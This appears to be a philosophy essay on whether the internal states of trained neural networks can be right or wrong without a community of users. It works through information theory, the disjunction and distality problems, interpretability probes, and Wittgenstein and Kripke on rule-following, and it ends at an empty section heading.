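# Can the internal states of trained AI models be right or wrong about something without a shared practice of use?

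## What do thin and thick information mean?

A trained neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image classifiers, has internal states that vary with things in the world. In a vision model, for example, certain numbers rise when the model receives a photograph of a dog but stay near zero for photographs of cars. Engineers say that such a state "detects" or "represents" dogs. If the same numbers rise for a photograph of a wolf, philosophers ask whether the state is wrong or simply responds to wolves as well. It can be wrong only if some standard makes it a state for dogs rather than for dogs and wolves alike. Words have such a standard, and on one influential view it comes from a community whose members use the words, correct one another and so settle what counts as correct use. No community uses a network's internal states in this way, and whether those states can still be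 right or wrong is disputed.

The dispute depends on the difference between two senses of "information". Thin information is a causal or statistical link between a state and something else, and it exists whether or not anything counts as an error. Thick information is content with a standard of correctness, so a state that has it can be wrong about its subject.

### Smoke, a fuel gauge and a shout

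A walker sees what looks like smoke behind a hill and concludes that something is burning there. Smoke is a reliable sign of fire because fires produce it. If she climbs the hill and finds only dust from a quarry, she was wrong, but the dust was not wrong about anything.

If a car's fuel gauge is stuck at "full" while the tank is nearly empty, people would say the gauge is wrong even if no driver had looked at it yet. A physicist who traced the wiring would find a corroded contact and an ordinary chain of causes, but no error. The gauge counts as wrong because its purpose is to show how much fuel there is.

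If someone in a theatre smells a scorched spotlight and shouts "Fire!" when nothing is burning, the shout is false even if everyone ignores it. This is because the shouter didn't choose what the English word "fire" means, and being frightened doesn't change its meaning. The shout also carries thin information. A listener could learn from it that the shouter is near the stage, speaks English and has a sore throat, but the shout doesn't mean any of these things.

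The British philosopher H. P. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, offered tests for distinguishing the kind of meaning smoke has from the kind a shout has. Anyone who says "Those spots mean measles" cannot go on to say that the patient hasn't got measles. But a passenger who says that three rings on the bell mean that the bus is full can add that it isn't full and the conductor has made a mistake. Grice called the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the rings nonnatural. Two of his other tests are whether we can put what is meant in quotation marks ("the bus is full") and whether we can infer that somebody, here the conductor, meant it or at least should have. The rings pass both tests and the spots fail both, since the closest paraphrase for the spots is "The fact that he has those spots means that he has measles".

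Grice argued that a learned connection is not enough for nonnatural meaning. People tend to put on a tail coat when they are about to go to a dance, and onlookers who have learned this draw the right conclusion, but the tail coat does not nonnaturally mean anything. He thought nonnatural meaning requires a certain kind of intention. Roughly, a person means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief, and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce it. In Grice's example, a jealous husband will become suspicious if he sees a photograph of his wife with another man, even by accident, but a drawing of the same scene will make him suspicious only if he takes the person who drew it to be telling him something.

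That account is demanding, and the fuel gauge does not meet it because nobody utters the position of the needle. Grice had the same difficulty with traffic lights. The change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but it sounds odd to say that somebody meant this by it, so he settled for "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions". Thick information is therefore a wider class than Grice's nonnatural meaning. It includes the shout, the bell, the traffic light and the gauge because each can be wrong, and it leaves open where the standard for being wrong comes from.

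### Measuring a correlation

Thin information has a mathematics, which the American engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948 in order to work out how to send messages over noisy channels. His starting point is entropy, the uncertainty about which of its possible states a source is in:

H(S) = − Σ P(s) log₂ P(s)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair die about 2.58 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Mutual information then measures how far the uncertainty about one variable S falls, on average, when one learns the value of another variable R:

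I(S; R) = H(S) − H(S | R) = Σ P(s, r) log₂ [ P(s, r) / (P(s) P(r)) ]

Here P(s, r) is the probability that s and r occur together, and P(s) P(r) is what that probability would be if they were independent. If they are independent, every ratio equals 1, every logarithm equals 0, and the mutual information is zero.

In a simplified example, a fuel tank is either full or empty, with equal probability. The gauge's needle points to "full" or "empty" and matches the tank nine times out of ten in either case. The two matching combinations have a probability of 0.45 each, and the two mismatches 0.05 each. Each tank state and each needle position has a probability of 0.5, so P(s) P(r) is always 0.25. The sum is 2 × 0.45 × log₂ 1.8 + 2 × 0.05 × log₂ 0.2, or about 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits, out of the 1 bit there is to learn about the tank. The same calculation for three other gauges gives the following.

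| Gauge | Mutual information with the tank | Share of readings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 bit | 0% |
| Right nine times in ten | 0.53 bits | 10% |
| Stuck at "full" | 0 bits | 50% |
| Wired backwards | 1 bit | 100% |

The stuck needle has no mutual information with the tank, and it is wrong half the time. The gauge wired backwards, whose needle points to "full" exactly when the tank is empty, has as much mutual information with the tank as a perfect gauge, but it is wrong every time. The formula doesn't distinguish these two gauges because it uses only how often states occur together. Swapping the letters on the dial would not change any term in the sum. Filling in the last column of the table requires knowing what the needle positions are supposed to show, which counting cannot establish.

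The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2024) describes the difference by three properties. When biologists say that a vervet monkey's alarm call carries information about a snake, they mean information that has a direction (the snake carries no information about the call), that can be inaccurate (there may be no snake), and that only some traits carry, and only about some things. Correlational information in Shannon's sense runs equally in both directions, has no accuracy conditions, and occurs in almost any physical system. Not everyone accepts this distinction. The entry cites Mann, who argued in 2020 that Shannon's theory already contains a theory of semantic information. But most of the work it surveys adds something to the correlation, usually a function, to get content.

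A state can be useful without being thick in this sense. Sunflowers, amoebae and photocells all exploit correlations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* points out, and they may do so without meaning. So a system's reliance on a correlation does not by itself show that anything in the system can be mistaken.

That entry calls the two sides environmental and semantic information. The literature on biology distinguishes correlational from semantic information, and Grice distinguishes natural from nonnatural meaning. These pairs do not coincide exactly, and "thin" and "thick" are shorthand for the contrast they share, not established terms. In *Thin versus thick accounts of scientific representation*, Poznic (2018) uses the words in a related way, but to sort theories of scientific representation, not kinds of information. Poznic calls an account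 thin if it only describes what a representation is and thick if it starts from what makes a representation adequate.

### From information to representation

The American philosopher Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, tried to build thick information out of thin. Shannon's quantities are averages over many signals, but Dretske objected that content cannot be averaged, since there is no mean of the news that one's grandmother has had a stroke and the news that one's daughter is getting married. He instead defined what a single signal carries. A signal r carries the information that s is F if the probability that s is F is exactly 1 given r and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given that prior knowledge alone.

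Dretske gave reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1, though the requirement looks extreme. If 0.9 were enough, a message could pass through two links, each with a probability of 0.91, and arrive with a probability of about 0.83. The information would be lost even though each link had preserved it. There is also no good place to set a lower threshold. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, someone who draws a ball without looking does not have the information that it is red. Dretske answered the objection that nothing is certain by saying that we always hold some background conditions fixed when we talk about information. For example, a voltmeter's spring could in principle turn to putty, but engineers do not count that possibility as noise in the meter.

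With those conditions fixed, a working fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank. By this standard, the stuck gauge does not, and neither does one that is right nine times in ten. No signal can carry the information that there is fuel when there is none. Dretske accepted this and said that false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. His notion is therefore thin in the same way as the meaning of Grice's measles spots. It is also stricter than mutual information, which comes in degrees.

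This is a problem for a theory of belief, because beliefs can be false. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental* counts it as one of two deep problems that led the approach to lose support. The other is that in nature hardly any state makes another certain. *Misinformation* (1989) describes informational theories' trouble with error as well known.

Dretske saw this problem and responded by separating a type of state from its particular occurrences. Blue ink on a map means water because map-makers use ink of that type to carry information about water. If a careless map-maker prints a blue patch over dry land, the patch carries no information about water but still means water, so the map is wrong there. Dretske proposed that structures in the brain acquire their roles through learning, since nobody assigns them. An adult shows a child birds and other things, with approval and correction,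 until some structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure that developed to carry information about birds has occurred without a bird, and the child has a false belief. According to the abstract of *Dretske on naturalizing the mind*, his later view was that the content of such a state is what its biological function makes it supposed to indicate.

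So representation depends on what a state is supposed to correlate with, rather than what it does correlate with. An account of representation therefore has to explain what sets this standard. People set it for the map. The child's case is less clear than Dretske made it look, because the adult who corrects the child already has the word "bird", so some or all of the standard may come from the adult's language rather than from the learning. Philosophers also dispute why the child's structure should mean "bird" rather than "bird or aeroplane", since it responds to both, and whether a history of learning can fix a function precise enough to settle this.

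### Two senses of "normative"

Philosophers call thick information normative, a word that is easy to misread because it has two meanings. It can mean that a state has a correctness condition, so that the state is right in some circumstances and wrong in others. It can also mean that something is subject to an "ought", a requirement that someone can meet or violate and for which others may hold them accountable.

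The stuck gauge has a correctness condition but no obligations to neglect, though people can blame its manufacturer. Now suppose a prankster shouts "Fire!" in the theatre as a lie, unaware that a fire has broken out backstage. His shout is correct, but he ought not to have made it, at least not for his reasons. The man who smelled the spotlight shouted something false, but he may have done what he ought to have done.

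Biological functions involve a third use of "supposed to" that resembles the other two. A heart is supposed to pump blood, and one that doesn't is malfunctioning, though nobody blames it. But a heart has no content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing biological information, so it cannot be false even when it fails. Having a function is therefore not enough for thick information. The function must also concern the state of something else, as the fuel gauge's does.

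Philosophers disagree about whether the two senses of "normative" can be separated where meaning is concerned. Some think that to mean anything by a sign is already to be bound by a rule for its use, and that only a community can hold anyone to a rule. Because that is a substantive claim, the terminology should not decide it in advance. "Normative content" therefore means only content that can be correct or incorrect, whether or not it is about ethics. "The tank is full" and "that was cruel" are both normative content in this sense, because each could be wrong.

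### States that nobody wrote

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on a new list, whose entries are called activations. Programmers write the layout of the layers and the training procedure, but training sets the weights. It runs the network on many examples and adjusts each weight to reduce the error on some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. A learned state is an activation pattern, direction or feature inside a model that training produced and nobody wrote by hand. If a layer has a thousand activations, one can treat them as the coordinates of a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a particular weighted mixture of them. Learned states come without labels, unlike the fuel gauge, whose dial an engineer marked with an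 "F" at one end.

To say what such a state is about, we have to distinguish the state from its content. The vehicle of a representation is the physical or computational state that carries the content. Winning and Bechtel (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Philosophy of Mind*, give black ink on a page and patterns of electricity along a wire as examples. The word "fire" can be a sound in a theatre or red paint on a door, two vehicles with much the same content. Strictly speaking, only the content can be right or wrong, not the needle position, sound wave or activation that carries it.

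AI researchers often use the word "feature" for both the vehicle of a representation and its content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay that applies the philosophers' distinction to AI, collects examples from a 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues. That paper describes features as connected by weights, which makes them parts of the network, but it also mentions "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of the dog. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this confusion hides two separate lines of research. One concerns vehicles, such as whether a single neuron or a direction spread over many neurons carries a representation. The other concerns content, such as whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things. Researchers may locate a vehicle exactly and still not know its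 content.

Researchers have two main tools for studying learned states. A probe is a small classifier that they train to detect a property from a model's internal activations. To test for truth, they might give a language model several thousand statements, half true and half false, and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a weighted sum of those activations that separates the true statements from the false ones, and try it on statements not used in the fitting. If the probe is right nine times out of ten on a balanced test set, the activations have at least 0.53 bits of mutual information with the property, by the same arithmetic as for the gauge. This is a finding about thin information. The researchers supplied the labels "true" and "false", and the model may not use what the probe detects. Williams and colleagues report that the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann raised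 this second point against early claims to have found a language model's beliefs, arguing that a state that carries information must also drive suitable behaviour to qualify as a belief.

Interventions test whether the model uses an internal state. Researchers change the state directly and observe the effects downstream. They can set it to zero (ablation), overwrite it with the value it had on some other input (patching), or push the activations along a chosen direction (steering). If a push along the supposed truth direction makes the model continue as though a false statement were true, the state has a causal role in what the model does. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, and most theories of representation require something like it. But a causal role is still a causal link, and causal links are thin. If the needle of the stuck gauge were connected to a valve that shuts off the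 engine, it would have a large effect, but that effect would not explain why "full" is the wrong reading. The reading would still be wrong because the gauge's makers built it to show the fuel level.

Williams and colleagues define a representation as an internal component whose function is to encode information about something external and so to drive appropriate behaviour. Probes provide evidence about whether the component carries the information, and interventions provide evidence about whether that information drives behaviour. Neither alone establishes the component's function, which is what would make an occurrence of it an error. A gauge gets its function from its manufacturer, and the word "fire" gets its function from its speakers. If nobody wrote a learned state and no community uses it, what could make it wrong?

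## Why does correlation not settle what a state is about?

Correlation does not single out the content we expect a learned state to have, as a small example shows. On the simplest correlational account, a state would be about whatever it correlates with best, and it would be wrong whenever it occurred without that thing. No teacher, designer or community would be needed to set the standard, because it would be enough to count how often the state and each candidate occur together.

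### Horses and cows at night

Suppose a vision model runs on 1,000 images, of which 400 show horses, 50 show cows at night and 550 show neither. One learned state is active on 380 of the horse images, 40 of the night cow images and none of the others. An engineer would probably call it a horse detector with 40 false alarms.

Mutual information gives no reason to prefer that label. The state fires on 420 of 1,000 images, so its entropy is 0.981 bits. It fires on 95% of the 400 horse images, which leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty about whether it fires when the image shows a horse. It fires on 40 of the other 600 images, which leaves 0.353 bits. The average remaining uncertainty, weighted by group size, is 0.4 × 0.286 + 0.6 × 0.353 = 0.327 bits. The state therefore shares about 0.65 bits with "horse" (0.981 − 0.327).

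The state fires on 420 of the 450 images in the category "horse or cow at night" and on none of the other 550. The uncertainty about whether it fires is again 0.353 bits within the category and zero outside it, which averages to 0.45 × 0.353 = 0.159 bits. The state therefore shares about 0.82 bits with this odder category.

| What the state is about | Mutual information | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
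| Horse | 0.65 bits | 40 | 20 |
| Horse or cow at night | 0.82 bits | 0 | 30 |
| Whatever makes it fire | 0.98 bits | 0 | 0 |

A rule that picks the strongest correlate therefore selects "horse or cow at night" over "horse", and the 40 false alarms no longer count as errors. If nothing restricts the candidates, the rule selects the one in the last row, the class of images that make the state fire. The state correlates perfectly with that class, and a state about it can never be wrong.

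The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem, named for the "or" that joins the things the state is said to be about. The problem doesn't depend on the numbers chosen here, because every mistake has some cause, and one can always add that cause to the list of things the state is about. For a thought of a dog, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives such causes as a fox in poor light, a dose of LSD, and somebody asking what kind of animal is named "Fido".

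English speakers find "horse or cow at night" an unnatural category, and they have a short word for horses but none for the mixture. But the state is not a word of English, so anyone who objects that the mixture is not a real category needs to explain why English categories should determine what the state is about.

### The animal, the light or the pixels?

A second problem is that the state correlates with every link in the causal chain that leads to it. A horse reflects light, the light reaches a camera, the camera records pixel values, and the first layers of the network turn these into activations that set off the state. Correlation therefore does not settle which link the state is about. Philosophers call this the distality problem.

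Choosing the strongest correlate gives a bad answer here too. A trained network normally computes the same activations from the same pixels, so the pixels determine whether the state fires, and the state shares all of its 0.98 bits with them. No more distant cause can share more. By this rule, the state would be about patterns of pixels, and firing for a cow at night that produced the right pattern would not be an error. For a language model, the nearest causes are text, and horses affect the model only through what people wrote about them.

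The same problem arises with brains. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián discuss a brain region that neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. Activity there should correlate at least as well with earlier activity in the visual system as with faces, because that earlier activity triggers it. A theory that decides what a state represents by strength of correlation would then imply that the region represents another part of the brain.

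Schulte proposed in 2018 that a perceptual state is about a distant object only if a constancy mechanism produces the state. Such a mechanism keeps the response steady while the object's image changes with distance or lighting. The proposal has some appeal for vision models, which can respond to a horse from many angles. But Schulte had to add a naturalness condition to rule out disjunctive contents, and *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* objects that this condition is ad hoc.

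### Three attempts at repair

Dretske's remedy was to let the learning period fix the content, as with the child who learns "bird". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections from Fodor. One is that people have no definite moment when learning stops and use begins. This matters less for a network, because its engineers can often say when they froze the weights.

His other objection does carry over. Suppose no cow appeared at night during training. If one had appeared on the last day, the state would have fired on it too, so we can just as easily say that training produced a state for "horse or cow at night". The natural answer, that the trainers meant horses, makes the content depend on their intentions, and the theory was supposed to explain content without relying on anyone's intentions.

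Fodor's own repair, asymmetric dependence, compares causal links with one another. A state means "horse" if it is a causal law that horses cause it, and if everything else that causes it does so only because horses do. If horses stopped causing the state, cows seen at night should stop causing it too, but if those cows stopped causing it, perhaps because someone lit the field, horses should still cause it. The dependence also has to hold at a single time. Otherwise Pavlov's dogs would be a counterexample, since the bell made them salivate only because food had done so earlier, and salivation doesn't mean food.

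This account sorts many cases correctly, but the encyclopedia reports several objections. A microelectrode can set off a brain state whether or not dogs or horses can, so its ability to do so depends on neither. Researchers routinely do the equivalent to networks when they patch or steer activations. Another objection concerns the sensory links between horses and the state. If horses changed their appearance, they would stop setting off the state, but the old image would still set it off, so the state seems to be about the image. And if many different images can each set it off, there may be no single link on which all the others depend.

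The claim that cows seen at night set off the state only because horses do may also be circular. The obvious explanation is that an observer mistakes the cow for a horse, which presupposes that the state means "horse". In a network, one could look for the dependence in the mechanism, but it would be missing if the state fires because of a dark four-legged outline, since the links for horses and for night cows would both depend on the outline and neither would depend on the other.

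The third group of repairs still uses probabilities, but more carefully. Under Eliasmith's statistical dependence hypothesis, in a formulation that Artiga and Sebastián quote, a neural response gets its content from the set of causally related events on which it depends most strongly under all stimulus conditions. If average mutual information measures that dependence, the response depends more strongly on the horses and night cows together than on the horses alone.

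Marius Usher's rule does better. According to *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it. In the version that Artiga and Sebastián state, a state R represents a thing S if two conditions hold:

1. P(R | S) is higher than P(R | any other thing).
2. P(S | R) is higher than P(S | any other state).

In the example, the state fires on 95% of horses but on only 93% of the combined class of horses and night cows. The first condition therefore selects "horse", and the 40 firings on cows count as errors again. A combined class can never have a higher rate than the highest among its parts, because its rate is an average of theirs.

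But the same arithmetic favors ever narrower classes. If all 20 of the missed horses stood in fog, the state fires on 100% of "horses in clear air", so that class scores higher than "horse". One can prevent this by deciding in advance which classes to compare. Robert Rupert, who has a similar theory, allows only natural kinds. The choice of classes needs a justification, however, and the correlations don't provide one.

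Artiga and Sebastián also challenge the rule with a case of frequent error. Droneflies are harmless insects that look like honeybees, and predators avoid both. Suppose either insect sets off a predator's alarm state with probability 0.6, and droneflies make up 60% of the two populations. If the state means "bee", then 60% of these alarms are false. Usher's first condition cannot assign that meaning, because it requires bees to be more likely than droneflies to set off the alarm, and here they are equally likely. If bees evolved to look a little less typical, the condition would favor "dronefly". But if the state meant "dronefly", it would be hard to explain why the predator refuses a harmless meal.

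They add that, on such theories, killing some bees could change the content of an animal's state. This objection works better against a rule based on averages than against Usher's first condition, because killing bees doesn't change how likely any given bee is to set off the alarm. The dronefly case still holds without this objection.

Some states also represent two things. For example, different mixtures of wavelengths can produce identical responses in the eye, and Artiga and Sebastián think the resulting brain state represents both. If the "higher than" in Usher's rule is relaxed to allow such cases, the predator's alarm also counts as a correct state for "bee or dronefly". Statistics alone therefore can't distinguish an ambiguous state from a systematic mistake.

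In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher (2004) ties a state's content to its present responses and accepts that the content changes when the responses do. He cites an experiment in which monkeys learned to tell cats from dogs and then learned a different task. Some of their neurons first responded to cats and later to animals with long legs, and Usher holds that these neurons now represent long-legged animals. He regards misrepresentation as ordinary noise in categorisation, which requires no malfunction. This explains occasional errors well. But if a state that represented dogs drifted until it responded better to foxes than to dogs, on this view it would now represent foxes, and we could not call it a bad dog detector.

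Even a perfect rule of this kind would only determine which of several things a representation is about. Artiga and Sebastián point out that it would not explain why the state is a representation at all, since almost everything carries information about something. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further and hold that covariance is never content.

In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober took 8 basic theories that use only probabilities and causes, formed 240 hybrids of them, and tested whether any could solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem. Some solve one or the other, but none solves both. Theorists still propose new versions. In *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, Weissglass (2020) claims to solve misrepresentation and disjunction with information theory, but passing Roche and Sober's test would also require solving the distality problem.

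### The same problem inside a network

The alignment researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen brought this debate to researchers who study the internals of neural networks in their dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* (2025). They imagine an activation vector for horses that a cow seen at night activates by mistake. A researcher looking for a vector that is active if and only if horses are present will reject this one as polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several different things. But it may be a horse vector that is sometimes wrong.

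The records of what the state fires on are the same either way. Commenters on the dialogue also suggested that the research tool might have produced the mixture, in which case the model's true cat detector, say, might not be fooled by raccoons. Others suggested that a network could recognise objects perfectly well with components for "horse or night cow or submarine", if it had enough of them in a suitable arrangement. The disjunction would then be the right description, and it would be a mistake to look for a horse vector.

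Petersen says that when an image classifier labels a raccoon a cat, people can call this an error only because they apply their own standard, that the classifier should pick out cats. Wentworth and Petersen look for a standard in the state's function, meaning what training optimised it to do.

One commenter rejected that and proposed prediction instead. On this view, the state is mistaken when it fires on a cow at night if and only if it causes the observer to make bad predictions. If she confidently expects to see a horse when the torch goes on, and then sees a cow, she was wrong in an objective, physical sense. If she had expected brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, her state may have meant "horse or cow at night". This improves on correlation because the two readings of the state lead to different expectations, which we can check.

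But a prediction can itself be right or wrong, so the reply explains one state's error by another's and leaves the second unexplained. We don't notice this with a human observer because we assume her expectations are about what the torch will show. In a network, the expectation is another activation pattern, and we still have to explain why it is about brown fur and not about whatever else activates it.

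The most promising solution is to consider only the model's output. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and during training a program compares these probabilities with the piece that follows. A confident wrong guess scores badly, and nobody has to interpret an internal state to score it. However, the numbers count as probabilities of the next piece of text because engineers wrote the comparison that way, so the standard comes from the training set-up, not from correlation.

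Predicting text well is a different standard from describing the world correctly. Petersen observes that a language model that writes "the earth is flat" may, by its own standard, be predicting the text quite well, even though the statement is false.

Even if we grant that a model's predictions have content, it is too strong to say that a state is wrong if and only if it leads to a wrong prediction. A state that misrepresents a cow at night as a horse may lead only to the prediction of four legs and a tail, which is correct. A state that fires on a real horse may lead to a wrong prediction because a later layer adds stripes. A failed prediction shows that something went wrong along the way, but to attribute the error to one state, we need to know what that state was supposed to contribute.

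### Does similar structure fix content?

All of these proposals match one state with one kind of thing. Another tradition compares the relations among states with the relations among the things they represent. A map represents a city because the distances between its marks correspond to distances between streets, and perhaps a network's states represent the world in the same way.

Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that relations between a system's internal states do not represent relations in the world just by matching them. The system must also have operations that use those relations. Transformers, the current kind of language model, have attention heads that compare activation vectors with each other, so the distances between vectors affect the result. Recurrent networks, an older design, encode the text so far in a single running vector, and no operation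 compares the vectors for different words. On Mallory's account, relations between those vectors would not represent anything, however closely they matched the world.

Mallory first required a partial isomorphism, a one-to-one matching between some of the vehicles and some of the things they represent. After criticism from Corey Maley, he accepted that a homomorphism is the better notion. It also preserves structure, but it lets two vehicles stand for the same thing, and there is no reason to forbid such redundancy. (Usher's second condition, as Artiga and Sebastián complain, does forbid it.)

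Mallory's condition narrows down which relations inside a model could matter, but it does less to settle what they are about. He assumes from the start that networks can come to represent the data they learn from. The same structure can match more than one thing. Seven vectors arranged in a ring match the days of the week and the seven notes of a scale equally well. An attention head that uses the distances around the ring would use the same distances whether the vectors represented days or notes.

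Photographs raise the same problem. In an example from Dennis Stampe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a photograph of Judy resembles her identical twin Trudy just as closely, so resemblance can't be what makes it a photograph of Judy. A map with a street in the wrong place is wrong only if something has already made it a map of a particular city.

### When different models agree

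Even if structure inside one model does not fix its content, agreement among many models might. Huh and colleagues found that as models improve, their internal patterns become more alike, even when one model learned from images and another from text. In 2024, they proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks with different data and training goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

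The evidence comes from pairs of images and captions. A vision model maps each image to a point in its activation space, and a language model maps each caption to a point in its own. One measure finds the ten nearest neighbours of each image and of its caption, and counts how many they share. Another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the pairwise similarities among the images with those among the captions.

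Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked how much of this agreement arises by chance. They found two things that inflate the scores. Wider layers, which have more activations per input, get higher CKA scores even for unrelated data when the number of test items is limited. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair, so the reported score rises with the number of pairs.

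Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that each image goes with the caption of some other image, and to calculate the score again many times. This shows what the whole procedure yields when there is nothing to find. They then subtract a threshold τ, usually one that only 5% of chance scores exceed, and rescale the result so that perfect agreement is still 1:

calibrated score = max( (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

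If the raw score is 0.40 and the threshold 0.25, for example, the calibrated score is 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 1,024 image–text pairs and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, drawn from five vision families and three language families. For each measure, they correlated the score with the language model's ability. For CKA, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. Chance contributes very little to neighbour overlap, since random pairing would give about 10 in 1,023, or 1%. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, while the evidence for a shared overall geometry largely disappears. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

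A correlation of 0.45 is still above zero, and Gröger and colleagues claim only to have found little evidence of global convergence, not to have shown that there is none. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction can itself remove a trend, because the threshold for a best-of-many-layers score can rise with model size for reasons unrelated to agreement. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed a trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of single models. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its sign, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

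Neighbour overlap also has a weakness, because it falls sharply on larger test sets if researchers keep counting ten neighbours. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to scale. The ten nearest items in a larger set lie closer together, so the test depends on finer distinctions.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even if the convergence is real, it doesn't show what the models represent. Measures of alignment compare patterns of similarity, which can't distinguish correct representation from error or from a merely correlated structure. Landau and Keren object to inferring from similar encodings that models are recovering the structure of reality, though they don't mind engineers calling an internal encoding a "representation". They think a stronger case would require looking at what the encodings do within each system.

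They also see the findings of Gröger and colleagues as a practical instance of the disjunction problem. I think this confuses two problems. Shuffling the captions removes chance agreement, but the disjunction problem remains even when a correlation is genuine, as it is between the state in the example and night cows. If a vision model places a photograph of a night cow among the horses, and a language model does the same with the caption "a dark shape by the fence, probably a horse", their neighbour overlap rises to the same score as if both had placed a real horse correctly.

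## Why might content need a shared practice?

English speakers share the word "horse" and correct one another's use of it, so they can tell that a caption is wrong if it calls a cow seen at night a horse, even if two models agree on it. Some philosophers think that a state can be right or wrong only through such a practice, so a learned state that no community uses could be neither. There are four main arguments for this view, and each has met a serious reply.

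### Argument 1: seeming right is not being right

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who keeps a diary of a sensation, writing "S" on each day he has it. Nobody else can observe the sensation, and the man can't define "S" in other words. He can only go by his impression that today's sensation is the same as the earlier ones, and nothing would reveal a mistake. Wittgenstein concluded that whatever seems right to the diarist will be right, so we can't talk about "right" here.

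The argument for a shared practice applies to any sign. A sign has a standard of correctness only if some uses of it would be incorrect. If the only test is the user's own inclination, every use passes. Correctness therefore needs a test independent of that inclination. A public practice provides one, because other people can tell the user that a use is wrong.

Like Wittgenstein's diarist, a learned state that is about "whatever makes it fire" has no standard by which it could be wrong. Adding a second component that reads the same activations and agrees with the first doesn't provide one. Wittgenstein compared this kind of check to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

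Critics accept the need for an independent test but deny that it must come from other people. Suppose a castaway counts the days by cutting a notch in a post every morning. One night she sees a full moon a day earlier than her notches predict, and she realises that she missed a morning when she had a fever. She has found out alone that a count that seemed right to her was wrong, so it seems possible to follow a rule without other people.

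Someone who thinks content needs a shared practice can reply that the moon shows she made a mistake only if the notches are meant to count days. If they count the mornings on which she cut a notch, the total was right. Kripke allowed that a physically isolated person can follow rules, but he thought that when we say so, we judge that person by our community's criteria.

Philosophers also disagree about how much contact with other people a rule-follower needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports that Claudine Verheggen distinguishes two social views. Communitarians hold that a speaker must mean by her words what some community means by them. Interpersonalists hold only that she must have used some of her words to communicate with somebody. Verheggen defends the interpersonalist view, drawing on Donald Davidson, and argues that people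 become aware that they could be mistaken only by talking with another person about a world they share. A castaway who grew up among other people meets the interpersonalist condition. A model's learned state meets neither condition, since nobody means anything by it or has used it to talk to anyone.

### Argument 2: plus and quus

The castaway's notches fit two rules, and the American philosopher Saul Kripke argued in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) that every sign has this problem. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some limit, and a small one keeps the example simple.) Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

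x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

If the sceptic is right, she should have answered 5. Every sum she has ever done fits quus as well as it fits plus.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out the commonsense view that she has learned a general rule, which already determines the sum of any two numbers. But she learned it from a limited number of examples and some verbal instructions, and the sceptic can reinterpret both. If her teacher told her to put two heaps together and count them, perhaps she took "count" to mean something that matches counting only for small heaps. Even if she knew everything about her past behaviour and her own mind, she would still have to say which fact makes "plus" mean addition, so the sceptic's challenge doesn't depend on doubting her memory.

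The obvious candidate is her disposition to answer with the sum, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three problems with it:

- Her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she had read them, and a function that departs from addition only for those numbers fits her equally well.
- People can be disposed to make mistakes. A man who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If his dispositions fix what he means, 28 is the correct answer.
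- A disposition concerns what she will say, and Kripke thought that meaning concerns what she should say.

Kripke gave up looking for a fact about the individual and instead described when a community is entitled to say that someone means addition by "plus". The community may say so if her answers agree with its own often enough, especially in easy cases, and her wrong answers are rarely bizarre. These judgments are useful because shoppers, for example, can use them to decide which grocers to trust to count out five apples.

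### A network whose every answer we can list

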